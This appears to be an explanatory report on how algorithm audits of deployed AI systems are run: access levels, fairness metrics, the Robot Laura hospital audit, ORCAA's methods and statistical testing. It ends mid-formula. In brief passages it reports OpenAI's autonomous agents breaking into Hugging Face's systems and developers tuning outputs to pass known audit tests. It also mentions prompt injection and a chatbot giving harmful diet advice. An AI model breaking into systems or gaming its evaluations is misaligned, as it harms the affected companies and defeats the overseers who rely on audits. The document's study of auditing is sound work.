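# Algorithm Audits of Deployed AI Systems: How Auditors Work and What They Find Behind Advertised Capabilities

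## What an algorithm audit is and how auditors measure performance

An algorithm audit is an independent, documented examination of a specific AI or automated decision system against stated claims, expectations or rules. The system might score defendants' risk of reoffending, rank job applicants, warn hospital staff about a patient or answer legal questions. Academics, journalists, consultants, regulators and staff at the companies that build the systems carry out audits. Their methods range from sending a website thousands of queries to reading its source code.

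Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list several purposes for an audit: checking that a system complies with the law, certifying it against an industry standard, testing its designers' claims, overseeing an organisation's internal practices, and searching for vulnerabilities. They compare AI with the American car industry, where manufacturers must disclose their vehicles' fuel economy and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the figures. Until recently, hardly any law required a comparable check on an AI product.

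### The definition and its borders

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" that evaluates the target against articulated expectations and aims at accountability. A paper on fairness in general is not an audit because it has no identified target. Accountability means that somebody could act on the result, so a benchmark score that nobody intends to act on is not an audit either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, adopts this definition. The definition in *Auditing AI*, a 2026 MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, puts the seller's promises first. It calls for a thorough and methodical check of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to a system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*).

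Sources disagree about where internal testing ends and auditing begins. Birhane and colleagues require only that auditors be operationally separate from the team that engineered the system, so employees in another department can qualify. Diakopoulos similarly would call a product team's check on its own work "evaluation" or "assurance". The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, uses "audit" more broadly to include internal assurance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers the term "assurance" because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive.

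Definitions of an audit differ on how much access the auditor needs. For the most advanced general-purpose systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "audit" for work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". In Penn Engineering's interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of *Auditing AI*, says auditors probe a system without direct access to its internals, and typically without the company's cooperation. An outsider who tests a public chatbot is therefore doing a standard audit by Metaxa's description, but the work would not qualify as an audit under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

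Birhane and colleagues count journalism among the fields in which people regularly conduct audits, and the news organisation ProPublica conducted the best-known audit, of a criminal risk score. But a report that one user received one bad recommendation is not an audit, because a single result can have many causes and showing a pattern takes systematic measurement.

Impact assessments are the hardest to classify. Before using a system, an organisation usually sets out what harm it might do and how the organisation will reduce that harm. Canadian federal institutions must complete a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation before a system goes into production. A form that an institution fills in about its own system hardly meets the test of independence, yet Cen and Alur class the data-protection impact assessments required by European law as internal audits. The German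 Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that "audit" in a law may mean either a self-assessment of this kind or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

### From paired testers to fake accounts

The audit method predates the software it is now used to test. According to *AI Auditing*, a set of university course slides by Head and Metaxa, activists began visiting housing providers in the 1940s to see whether they treated people of colour equally. After Britain and the United States banned housing discrimination in the 1960s, researchers sent matched teams to apply in person for homes, jobs and services. If two applicants are alike in everything but race and only one gets the flat, race is the likely explanation. But no two testers are exactly alike, so later researchers switched to written applications, in which they could vary only the name. In the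 most famous of these studies, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names.

American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised booking system, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the country were using it to book seats on most airlines. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms* that American's employees noticed agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when it was a poor match for the request. The company then picked ranking criteria that favoured its own flights, which its staff called "screen science". Rival airlines compiled data on the search results, which Metaxa regards as one of the earliest known audits of such a system. American's president, Robert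 Crandall, testified that preferential display of the company's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building SABRE. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

Sandvig and colleagues drew on both traditions when they proposed the algorithm audit as a research method, and they named five designs for it:

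- In a *code audit* the researcher reads the algorithm itself. Few companies will hand it over, and reading it may settle little: when Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what the code did.
- In a *noninvasive user audit* the researcher asks ordinary users what a platform showed them, or asks them to share their results. The platform is undisturbed, but memories are unreliable and nothing has been varied on purpose, so causes are hard to establish.
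- In a *scraping audit* a script sends repeated queries and stores the answers. A journalist at The Atlantic used this approach to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix.
- In a *sock puppet audit* programs pose as users through fake accounts. This is the paired test in software, since the researcher decides exactly how two accounts differ.
- In a *crowdsourced audit* hired or volunteer users take the place of the programs.

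Sandvig and colleagues thought the last design the most promising, partly for legal reasons. In 2014 they feared that scraping and fake accounts would expose researchers to prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whereas a person paid to use a website is an ordinary user. They also saw that the new audits would make enemies in a way the old ones had not. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no particular landlord mattered much to the result, whereas an audit of a search engine investigates a single company.

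### Who audits, and what they can see

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, sorts auditors by their relationship to the auditee, the organisation that developed or deployed the system being audited.

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. Internal auditors have broad access, but the public rarely learns what they find. One exception came in 2018, when the press reported that Amazon had dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines the system, as when the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue's hiring software. Third-party auditors, such as ProPublica, have no contract with the organisation they audit and no obligation to it.

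Sources differ on how to classify a consultant paid by the company being audited. Such a consultant is a second-party auditor in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an "internal" auditor for Birhane and colleagues, an "external" one for Cen and Alur, and potentially a "third-party" one in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The choice of label has financial and reputational consequences. When pymetrics, another hiring-software company, promoted a study of its product as a "third-party audit", researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors.

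Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual terms, which come from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and can train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers material surrounding the model, including source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. All access beyond black-box can be called inside access.

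Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. They say that it exposes no trade secrets, that the same test still works after the developer changes the model, and that nobody can doubt the recorded outputs came from the system. They concede that it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues, who are more critical, argue that an auditor cannot try every possible input and so finds only the failures that the chosen inputs trigger. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

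In practice, the most independent auditors tend to have the least access to the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) associates internal teams with white-box access, trusted outside auditors with grey-box access, and independent researchers and civil society groups with black-box access. Regulators are a partial exception, since they may get grey-box or white-box access without belonging to the company.

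Auditors with a higher level of access also don't always have the lower levels, such as the ability to query a model, which any chatbot customer has. After OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the two sides had agreed on seven questions in advance and that the investigators could not query the main model involved in the breach.

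### Measuring performance: 1,000 cases

Once auditors have a system's predictions and know what really happened, most of their measures come out of one small table. Suppose a retailer takes on 1,000 seasonal workers. A screening tool scores all of them on the first day, but managers never see the scores. When the season ends, the managers name 100 people they would hire again. The tool had recommended 150. (The numbers are invented.)

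| | Managers would rehire | Managers would not rehire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Tool did not recommend | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The event the tool tries to predict is that managers want a worker back. *Prevalence* is the share of cases in which the event occurs (100 of 1,000, or 10%). The *detection rate*, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of events that the tool flags (60 of 100, or 60%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-events that it flags (90 of 900, or 10%). *Precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are events (60 of 150, or 40%).

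People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision. Six in ten of the tool's recommendations are wrong, though its false-positive rate of 10% might suggest that only one in ten is. The false-positive rate divides the 90 mistakes by the 900 workers nobody wanted back, while precision is the share of correct recommendations among the 150 workers the tool picked. Precision also falls as the event becomes rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same. Accuracy, the figure most familiar from advertising, is less useful than either. The tool is right about 870 of the 1,000 workers, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 87% accurate, even though a tool that recommended nobody would be 90% accurate.

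All of these figures depend on the cut-off. If the tool gives scores from 0 to 100 and recommends everyone above 70, lowering the cut-off to 60 can raise the detection rate and the false-positive rate but cannot reduce either. The *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", measures the ranking itself and needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a worker drawn at random from the 100 has a higher score than one drawn at random from the 900, with a tie counting as half. Coin-tossing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

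An auditor who sees only "recommended" or "not recommended" can calculate an AUC for that two-level score. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs. In 60 × 810 = 48,600 of them, the tool recommended the right worker and passed over the other. In another 37,800, it gave both workers the same result. These ties count as half, adding 18,900, so the AUC is 67,500 / 90,000 = 0.75. The full scores might give a higher or lower AUC. An employer cannot use an AUC alone to work out how many recommendations will turn out wrong, because it takes no account of prevalence or of where the vendor set the cut-off.

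The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. It is central to the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools. Suppose a tool assesses 500 men and 500 women and recommends 90 of the men (18%) and 60 of the women (12%). The impact ratio for women is 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, but it doesn't prove discrimination, and a higher ratio doesn't rule it out. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picked people who would do the job well, so a tool that chose at random would usually pass.

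Suppose that 50 men and 50 women were worth rehiring, and that the tool recommended 36 of those men and 24 of those women. Its detection rate is 72% for men and 48% for women, so a critic can fairly say that it overlooks good women. Its precision is 40% for both groups, because 36 of the 90 men and 24 of the 60 women it recommended were worth rehiring, so the vendor can fairly reply that a recommendation is equally reliable for men and women.

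ProPublica and the developer of the COMPAS risk score used different measures of fairness. ProPublica pointed to a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, so that a given score corresponded to the same risk of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that different audits of the same data may produce conflicting verdicts unless fairness is clearly defined beforehand. Auditors therefore have to state which fairness measure they will use, and why, before they analyze the data.

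The retailer is unusually easy to audit in one respect, because it hired every applicant. An ordinary employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so the bottom row of the table stays blank and the auditor cannot calculate the detection rate.

### Four ways to differ from the advertising

A system may perform worse than its seller claims, as when a tool advertised as detecting 90% of cases detects 60%. It may predict something other than what its seller claims, as when software meant to find the sickest patients instead forecasts medical costs. Its method may be simpler than the seller claims, as when a "deep learning" product applies a handful of fixed rules. Or people may do work that the seller credits to software, as when clerks type in receipts that an app supposedly reads.

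The table of 1,000 cases is designed to reveal the first of these gaps, and black-box access may be enough to fill it in, but the table can mislead an auditor about the second. Developers often train a model on a *proxy target*, a recorded quantity that stands in for what users care about, because the records exist and the real quantity is hard to measure. For example, a model that uses costs as a proxy for illness will have an excellent AUC if it predicts costs very well and is checked against costs. An auditor can detect the problem only by finding out what the training target was or obtaining a separate measure of how ill the patients are.

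A product that relies on a simpler method than advertised, or on hidden human labour, may still produce good outputs. Clerks read receipts well, so if they do the work credited to an AI receipt reader, every measured result could match the advertised performance. An auditor generally needs the code, the payroll, internal documents or a witness to discover that clerks are involved.

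## How a commissioned audit is carried out

In a commissioned audit, someone with influence over a system hires an auditor and arranges for the developer to cooperate. The auditor can then interview engineers, request records and find out how staff use the output, which outsiders can rarely do. In return for this access, the auditor agrees beforehand with the other parties on what the audit will cover.

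Few of these audits become public. One exception is the 2021 audit of Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient's condition is likely to worsen. By 2021, Laura had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. Eticas carried out the audit, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), writing for Eticas in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, know of no other second-party audit from Latin America whose full report is public.

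### Contract and scope

Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the Laura audit second-party in their text and third-party in a table. It was second-party, because Eticas worked for the system's backer and agreed its plan of analysis with the developer. The argument for "third-party" is that the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) hired Eticas, not the developer. But the bank's AI initiative, fAIr LAC, listed Laura among its pilots, and the project's page, fAIr LAC's *LAURA*, presents it as "an artificial intelligence platform for saving lives".

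In the IDB's audit report *Robô Laura* (2021), Eticas divides the work into four phases. The auditors first gathered basic facts about the system and the organisations behind it. They then checked whether they could audit the system and whether the people responsible would supply the necessary information. Next they negotiated the purpose, methods and deadlines of the analysis, and finally they carried it out.

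The audit had a narrow scope. Eticas would look for bias by sex and age in version 1.0 of the software, which dates from 2017. It would also review the software's usability, its acceptance by staff and its handling of personal data. The pandemic restricted fieldwork. The German Marshall Fund wants audits to state explicitly who is auditing, what the audit covers and why, partly so that readers can compare audits.

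ORCAA, a consultancy that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded in 2016, begins by specifying a single use case, because the same algorithm can need different audits for different uses. *Auditing as policy* (O'Neil, 2023) gives the example of a risk score for type 2 diabetes, which a doctor might use to keep a patient well but an employer might use as a pretext for rejecting an applicant. O'Neil concedes that nobody can comprehensively audit something as broad as ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed. An auditor of such a system can only examine one harm to one group at a time, such as disordered eating among teenagers on social media.

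### Mapping the system as staff use it

Laura's model takes five sets of vital signs from a 24-hour period, together with the patient's age, sex, room, ward and length of stay, and estimates the chance that the patient will die in hospital. The developers trained the general version on about 121,000 hospital visits. Death is a proxy for the "clinical deterioration" that the company offers to warn about, and many patients who deteriorate survive.

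If a hospital has five years of patient records, the company retrains the model on them. Other hospitals get the general version. Each hospital's medical team decides how high a score must be to count as high risk. Forty hospitals could therefore have forty set-ups with different error rates, but Eticas had data from only one of them.

Staff see the results on a screen, with the most critical patient in the centre. Patients in red need a new check every hour and those in yellow every three hours, although each hospital can change these intervals. A patient moves from "alert" to "observation" once someone enters at least three new vital signs.

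An accurate score is useful only if someone acts on it. The company told Eticas that doctors did not usually interact with the screen, and that hospitals responded to alerts differently. Eticas also reviewed an earlier before-and-after study of 60 patients at a private hospital. The average time to attend to a patient fell from 305 to 280 minutes once Laura was running, but the time to an antibiotic prescription did not change significantly.

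The interviews were a weak part of the audit. Eticas writes that it spoke to developers and to the clinical and nursing teams responsible for introducing Laura, but the two interviews it lists were with the company's technical team and with the system's managers and care coordinators. It took nurses' views from an earlier study at a charitable hospital and from the company's informal surveys. It lists no interviews with patients.

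### Asking people how the system could fail them

ORCAA's method centres on those conversations. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), a statement to a US Senate forum, describes the tool ORCAA uses for them, the Ethical Matrix. Each row is a group with a stake in the system, and each column is a concern. To identify these concerns, auditors ask representatives of each group how the system could fail or help them.

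The auditors then colour the cells. Red means the system could seriously harm the group or break a hard constraint such as a law. Yellow means it raises some worry, and green means it serves the group's interests. To judge severity, auditors consider how likely the harm is, how many people it would reach and how badly it would hurt them. ORCAA adapted the idea from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham.

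ORCAA sketches a matrix for a chatbot called Tessa in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, closed its telephone helpline, which Tessa was supposed to replace. That same month NEDA withdrew Tessa as well, after screenshots showed it giving harmful diet advice, such as keeping to a "safe daily calorie deficit". A company called X2AI had built it. In simplified form, the matrix looks like this:

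| | Gives sound advice | Gives harmful advice | Damages trust in NEDA | Costs less than the helpline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors with an eating disorder | Green | **Red** | Yellow | – |
| Other visitors | Green | Yellow | Yellow | – |
| NEDA | Green | Yellow | **Red** | Green |
| X2AI | Green | Yellow | Yellow | – |
| Psychologists and other practitioners | Green | Yellow | Yellow | – |

The red cells are the most urgent. ORCAA would test for harmful advice by having people try to trick Tessa into breaking its own rules, which is known as red teaming. NEDA could test for sound advice by regularly asking the chatbot a set of questions with known correct answers.

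ORCAA drew up this matrix as a thought experiment, without interviewing anybody, and it has no row for the five paid employees NEDA laid off when it closed the helpline. The loss of their jobs appears only as a green cell for NEDA. ORCAA does warn that auditors may not spot every stakeholder at first, and it recommends revising the matrix as new concerns emerge.

### Turning a concern into a measurement

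The claim that a hiring tool is unfair to women is too vague to test. O'Neil imagines a tool that gives each applicant a score from 1 to 100 and sorts applicants into low, medium and high tiers, which managers use to choose whom to interview. An auditor could compare men's and women's average scores, their shares of each tier or their chances of an interview. These measures may give different results. For example, if managers ignore the tiers, women could score lower than men on average and still be as likely to get an interview.

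Even a clear gap may have an acceptable explanation, such as a difference in experience. ORCAA's procedure for deciding this is called Explainable Fairness:

1. Choose an outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan.
2. Establish or estimate which group each person belongs to.
3. Compare the outcome across groups.
4. If there is a gap, consider whether some legitimate factor accounts for it.
5. Measure the gap again, allowing for the factors that everyone has accepted.

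O'Neil (2022), in *Explainable Fairness*, a set of slides, applies the procedure to car insurance. The outcome is the loss ratio, which is the share of a customer's premium that the insurer pays out in claims. A premium has to cover losses, expenses and profit, so:

loss ratio = losses ÷ premium = 1 − (expenses ÷ premium) − (profit ÷ premium)

This measure has the advantage of accounting for losses, so higher premiums for a group with more accidents need not count as unfair. It leaves only the share of the premium that goes to expenses and profit. O'Neil writes that insurers may be able to justify a difference in expenses between racial groups, but probably not a difference in profit.

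The first test is a regression with a single explanatory variable:

loss ratio = c + β₁ × race + error

Race is 1 for customers who are White, Asian or Pacific Islander and 0 for everyone else, so β₁ is the first group's average loss ratio minus the second's. Suppose the averages are 0.70 and 0.62. Then β₁ is 0.08, and the second group gets less back for the premiums it pays.

The insurer might reply that some costs are the same for every policy, so they take a bigger share of the premium on a cheap car. The auditor can add the car's value to the regression:

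loss ratio = c + β₁ × race + β₂ × value + error

Now β₁ measures the gap among customers whose cars are worth the same. If it falls to 0.01, the value of the car accounts for most of the original gap. If it stays near 0.08, the insurer needs a better explanation.

An insurer could make many gaps disappear by controlling for a factor that closely tracks race, so ORCAA proposes a balancing test. To decide whether a credit score is a legitimate factor, an auditor would divide the share of variation in loss ratios that the score explains by the share of variation in scores that race explains. Both shares are r² values from regressions. If they were 6% and 3%, the result would be 2. A factor passes if this result is high enough and the factor's link with race is weak enough.

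The slides leave those limits blank. In a comment on the slides, Jacob Appel wrote that ORCAA would probably have to allow the value of the car even if it were highly correlated with race, and added "we need to figure this out". O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel later set out the procedure in a law review article, *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (2024).

Under draft rules from Colorado's insurance regulator, which ORCAA assisted, a life insurer would have to investigate further if a racial gap in approvals was statistically significant and exceeded five percentage points. In measuring the gap, insurers could control for the type of policy, the size of the death benefit and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use.

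The factors an auditor controls for can decide the result. American mortgage lenders regard credit scores as an obvious measure of whether somebody will repay. But the scores have long counted mortgage payments, while rent payments began to count only in 2014, and not in all versions. That favours homeowners, and past discrimination in lending helped determine who owns a home today. An auditor who controls for credit scores may therefore explain away a gap that discrimination helped to create. ORCAA regards the choice of factors as a question of ethics and policy that statistics cannot settle.

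Financial institutions have more experience with such tests than most industries. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) report in *The Fair Lending Model* that institutions subject to US fair lending law have run algorithmic fairness programmes for decades, although outsiders knew little about how the programmes worked.

### Requesting the data

The choice of tests determines what data the auditor needs. For the car insurance test, ORCAA would request one row per policy, showing the customer's name and address, the premium and the losses. Names and addresses help the auditor estimate race, which companies often do not record. Auditors can also ask people their race or merge the records with another dataset, but O'Neil warns that getting this information can be a project in itself.

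Laura's developer supplied 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil, all from 2020. Each record listed the patient's sex, age and ward, the model's score, the cut-off, the resulting prediction, and whether the patient died or went home. Eticas had agreed to work with fully anonymous records and to keep the hospital's identity confidential.

These terms protected patients but prevented Eticas from testing for racial bias. The Laura records did not include race, or the names and addresses that might have helped to estimate it, even though Eticas's review of earlier research included a medical risk score that understated how ill Black patients were. The records also lacked income data, although Eticas had discussed poverty and unequal access to care as possible sources of bias.

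### Testing by subgroup

Eticas excluded the seven patients under 18, who were too few to analyse, and compared Laura's predictions with what happened to the rest. The table shows its results for all adults and for the youngest group.

| | Patients | Died | Laura predicted death | Correct predictions | Precision | Missed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,346 | 235 (17.4%) | 420 (31.2%) | 223 | 53.1% | 12 (5.1%) |
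| All women | 1,521 | 186 (12.3%) | 398 (26.2%) | 175 | 44.0% | 11 (5.9%) |
| Men aged 18–39 | 143 | 20 (14.0%) | 28 (19.6%) | 19 | 67.9% | 1 (5.0%) |
| Women aged 18–39 | 217 | 12 (5.5%) | 28 (12.9%) | 11 | 39.3% | 1 (8.3%) |

Laura predicted 1.8 times as many deaths as occurred among men and 2.1 times as many among women, but it missed only about one death in twenty. Eticas suggests that the overprediction may be deliberate, since a system that raises more alarms misses fewer patients.

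But the word "predicted" is misleading here. A patient counted as a predicted death if the model's estimated risk was at least 0.069, or about 7%. Even a perfectly calibrated model would raise many false alarms at that cut-off. The auditors called it arbitrary and thought it reflected the staff's capacity to respond more than an extreme risk of death.

The comparison of 31.2% with 17.4% therefore depends heavily on the alarm threshold the hospital chose. To check the scores themselves, Eticas split them into ten bands and compared the scores in each band with the share of patients in that band who died. The scores still seemed to overstate the risk for both sexes. They were least accurate in the middle of the range, where the difference between men and women was also widest.

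To compare subgroups, Eticas divided each group's precision and its rate of missed deaths by those of men aged 60 and over. It treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. The precision ratio fell outside this range for both men aged 18 to 39 (1.35) and women of the same age (0.78). The ratio for missed deaths was also too high for the younger women, at 1.43. Eticas concluded that Laura tends to underestimate the risk for women aged 18 to 39, and recommended that hospitals warn their staff.

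The data give little support for that conclusion. Low precision means many of the alarms were false, which is a sign of overestimating risk. Among young patients who died, Laura missed one of 12 women and one of 20 men. If it had flagged that one woman, the miss rate for young women would have been zero. Among patients aged 40 to 59 who died, it missed 4 of 52 women and 2 of 60 men. That difference is more suggestive, but the number of cases is still small.

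Most of the gap in precision arises because young women in this hospital died much less often than young men, and precision falls as an event becomes rarer. Laura raised false alarms at similar rates for the young women who survived (8.3%) and the young men who survived (7.3%). If its false-positive and detection rates had been the same for both groups, its precision for the women would still have been only about 43%. Eticas mentioned the high survival rate of young women as one possible cause, but the warning it proposed for hospital staff was about underestimated risk.

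The data also understate how useful the alarms were. When nurses respond to an alarm and save the patient, the record shows that the patient went home, and the alarm counts as a false alarm.

### Reporting and follow-up

Eticas based some of its recommendations on the interviews and documents. It advised the company to measure how often staff at different hospitals used Laura, and to publish a plain description of the model's purpose, data and errors. It also recommended that hospitals give this description to patients. Eticas found that Laura identified patients by bed number, which could make it easy to work out who they were, and asked the company to revise the practice.

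Based on the statistics, the auditors also recommended that the company recalibrate the model, especially near the cut-off, and then check how the change affected each group. They recommended that staff training cover the system's accuracy by group. Hospitals had been receiving overall error rates, but the company had not fully explained to all staff how accuracy differed between groups.

ORCAA defines the auditor's job more narrowly, as finding and measuring problems, and leaves solving them to others. But O'Neil does not think one inspection is enough, and compares an AI system to an aeroplane, which needs a cockpit as well as a check before take-off. Each serious concern gets a dial in the cockpit that somebody must keep watching, with a red line that triggers a response.

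Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements has many of these features. According to *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for the California Assembly, the settlement concerned whether Meta showed the ads unequally by race and gender. The test compares the people eligible to see an ad with those who saw it, measuring how much one distribution would have to shift to match the other. Meta must meet targets that tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks the results.

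Laura's developer had no comparable obligation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe what Eticas recommended in 2021 but not what the company did about it, though publication at least allows hospitals and patients to ask. Eticas had also audited a child-welfare risk model in 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report.

### Lighter assessments and a prototype for assurance

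Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and the German development agency GIZ carried out thirteen shorter reviews, called Responsible AI Assessments, in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The systems included a landslide warning model in Rwanda, crop mapping in the Indian state of Telangana and a chatbot for finding government services in Kenya. Germany's development ministry (BMZ), which funds the GIZ programme behind the reviews, likens the method to a car crash test in *Ethical crash test for AI*. GIZ's *Responsible AI Assessments* (2024) is a step-by-step guide for others who want to use the method.

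An assessment starts with a survey and a scoping call. The assessors then study documents, code, data or models, hold a detailed session with the developers and local experts, and write a report on the risks and how to reduce them. The assessments cover bias, privacy, reliability, governance, and security and misuse. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not call them audits, because they were less thorough and followed GIZ's needs instead of Eticas's full procedure.

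Most of the systems were at an early stage, so the assessors often looked at data collection before there was much performance to measure, when problems were easier to fix. For software that estimates coffee yields in Uganda from photographs, they advised balancing the number of men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before publishing them. In Rwanda, they recommended adding population and construction data so that the risk maps would reflect changes in where people live.

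One of the systems gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. It retrieves relevant passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Because the output is free text, a table of correct and incorrect predictions is of limited use. The assessors examined whether the answers were grounded in the documents, how the team chose its sources, and whether users could manipulate the model through their prompts.

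The team had done well on accuracy. It checked answers against a prepared set of questions, measured retrieval quality and had people review sensitive topics. But it had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in the text that a model reads, and no plan for responding to AI-related incidents. Several organisations supplied the data, models and services, which raised the question of who would be responsible if a farmer received bad advice.

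Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that in all thirteen systems the assessors found material risks that developers could act on. Short reviews can therefore be productive, although the evidence comes from the people who conducted them. Developers who followed the advice gained no certificate, regulatory credit or better access to funding, so whether they followed it depended on their goodwill.

Both formats rely on the auditor's judgement about whom to interview and what to ask. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to standardise those choices in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their prototype has four parts:

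- A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of a system's life, from deciding whether it is worth building to monitoring it in use.
- An interview protocol provides questions for each group, including managers, developers, users and affected communities.
- A maturity matrix compares both the development process and its results with good practice.
- A report template, which borrows from business accounting, includes recommendations for improvement.

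The researchers tried the prototype on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They concluded that the procedure worked in different settings and could find problems specific to each system, but that assessors need flexibility and must time the assessment well. This is early evidence, because the researchers were testing their own method and the experts could judge only how usable and effective it seemed. The prototype also requires less independence than its title may suggest, because the researchers count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system as a third party, which could include a contractor paid by the auditee.

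### What the agreed scope leaves out

Eticas could not have found out from a list of Laura's alerts that the model had learned to predict death, that each hospital chose its own cut-off or that doctors rarely used the screen. The main strength of a commissioned audit is that auditors can learn such things, which also helps them find practical remedies. An auditor who knows that doctors ignore a screen can recommend changing how the alerts reach them instead of improving the model, which would not help.

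But a commissioned audit can leave the most important claim about a product untested. TechEmerge's *AI provides early warning of patients at risk of clinical deterioration* reports on a 2019 pilot of Laura at a hospital group in Porto Alegre. General mortality fell from 6.36% to 4.39% on the floors that used Laura, which the page presents as a 30% reduction. For a hospital deciding whether to buy Laura, its effect on mortality matters far more than its precision among young women. Testing that effect would require a comparison with similar patients whose nurses had no access to the system. Eticas had agreed to study bias, usability and data protection, and all its patient records came from a hospital where Laura was already running.

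Commissioning also affects which systems are audited. In the AlgorithmWatch interview *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, O'Neil said that ORCAA's clients tend to have good and thoughtful algorithms, while the companies with the most destructive ones "would never hire me to audit them".

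## What an auditor can infer from limited queries, data and access

Eticas had records on 2,867 adult patients, but its warning about young women rested partly on a single missed death. Auditors who work without a contract often have far less evidence, perhaps a few hundred queries or a spreadsheet that the auditee chose to release. They can use statistics to estimate how firm a conclusion that evidence supports, and whether more data or deeper access would improve it.

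### The audit as a hypothesis test

Suppose a vendor claims that its hiring tool satisfies the four-fifths rule. Cen and Alur treat an audit of such a claim as a hypothesis test, a standard statistical procedure for deciding whether data contradict an assumption. The auditor first writes the requirement as a quantity, g, that is zero or negative when the system complies. For the four-fifths rule, g is 0.8 minus the impact ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.7 has a g of 0.1 and does not comply. The same notation can also express a limit on the worst harm any output may cause, or a rule that similar applicants must get similar scores.

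Nobody can measure g exactly, because that would require running every possible applicant through the tool. The auditor draws a sample and decides beforehand how to turn the results into a verdict. A wrong verdict is either a false alarm, which condemns a compliant tool, or a miss, which clears a non-compliant one. These are the auditor's errors, as distinct from the tool's own mistakes about applicants. Auditors usually cap the chance of a false alarm, often at 5%, and then look for the procedure that misses least. A stricter cap means more misses unless the auditor collects more data. The right cap depends on which error is worse, since a false alarm could drive away an honest vendor's customers, while a miss leaves applicants with an unfair tool.

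The auditor must also assume something about where the inputs come from. A sample of one employer's engineers is weak evidence about how the tool treats nurses. With black-box access, auditors can choose each query based on earlier answers, which Cen and Alur expect to reduce misses without raising the risk of false alarms. But queries chosen this way aren't a random sample of applicants, so the usual formulas for random samples don't apply.

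The verdict can also depend on what the auditor presumes. If the auditor presumes compliance, the tool passes unless the data show otherwise, so the vendor has reason to release as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the vendor has to supply enough evidence to clear itself. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's rules for hiring audits leave this choice open. The rules require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant", but a test can reject a presumption, never confirm it. So if the auditor presumes that a tool complies, and it does, collecting more data will not make the result significant.

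### Sampling error in an impact ratio

Suppose the tool recommends 40% of the women in a sample and 50% of the men, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. A different sample of applicants would probably have given a different ratio. To estimate how different, statisticians often use the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, which makes its errors lopsided. The standard error of the logarithm is:

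SE(ln ratio) = √[(1 − p₁) ÷ (n₁ × p₁) + (1 − p₂) ÷ (n₂ × p₂)]

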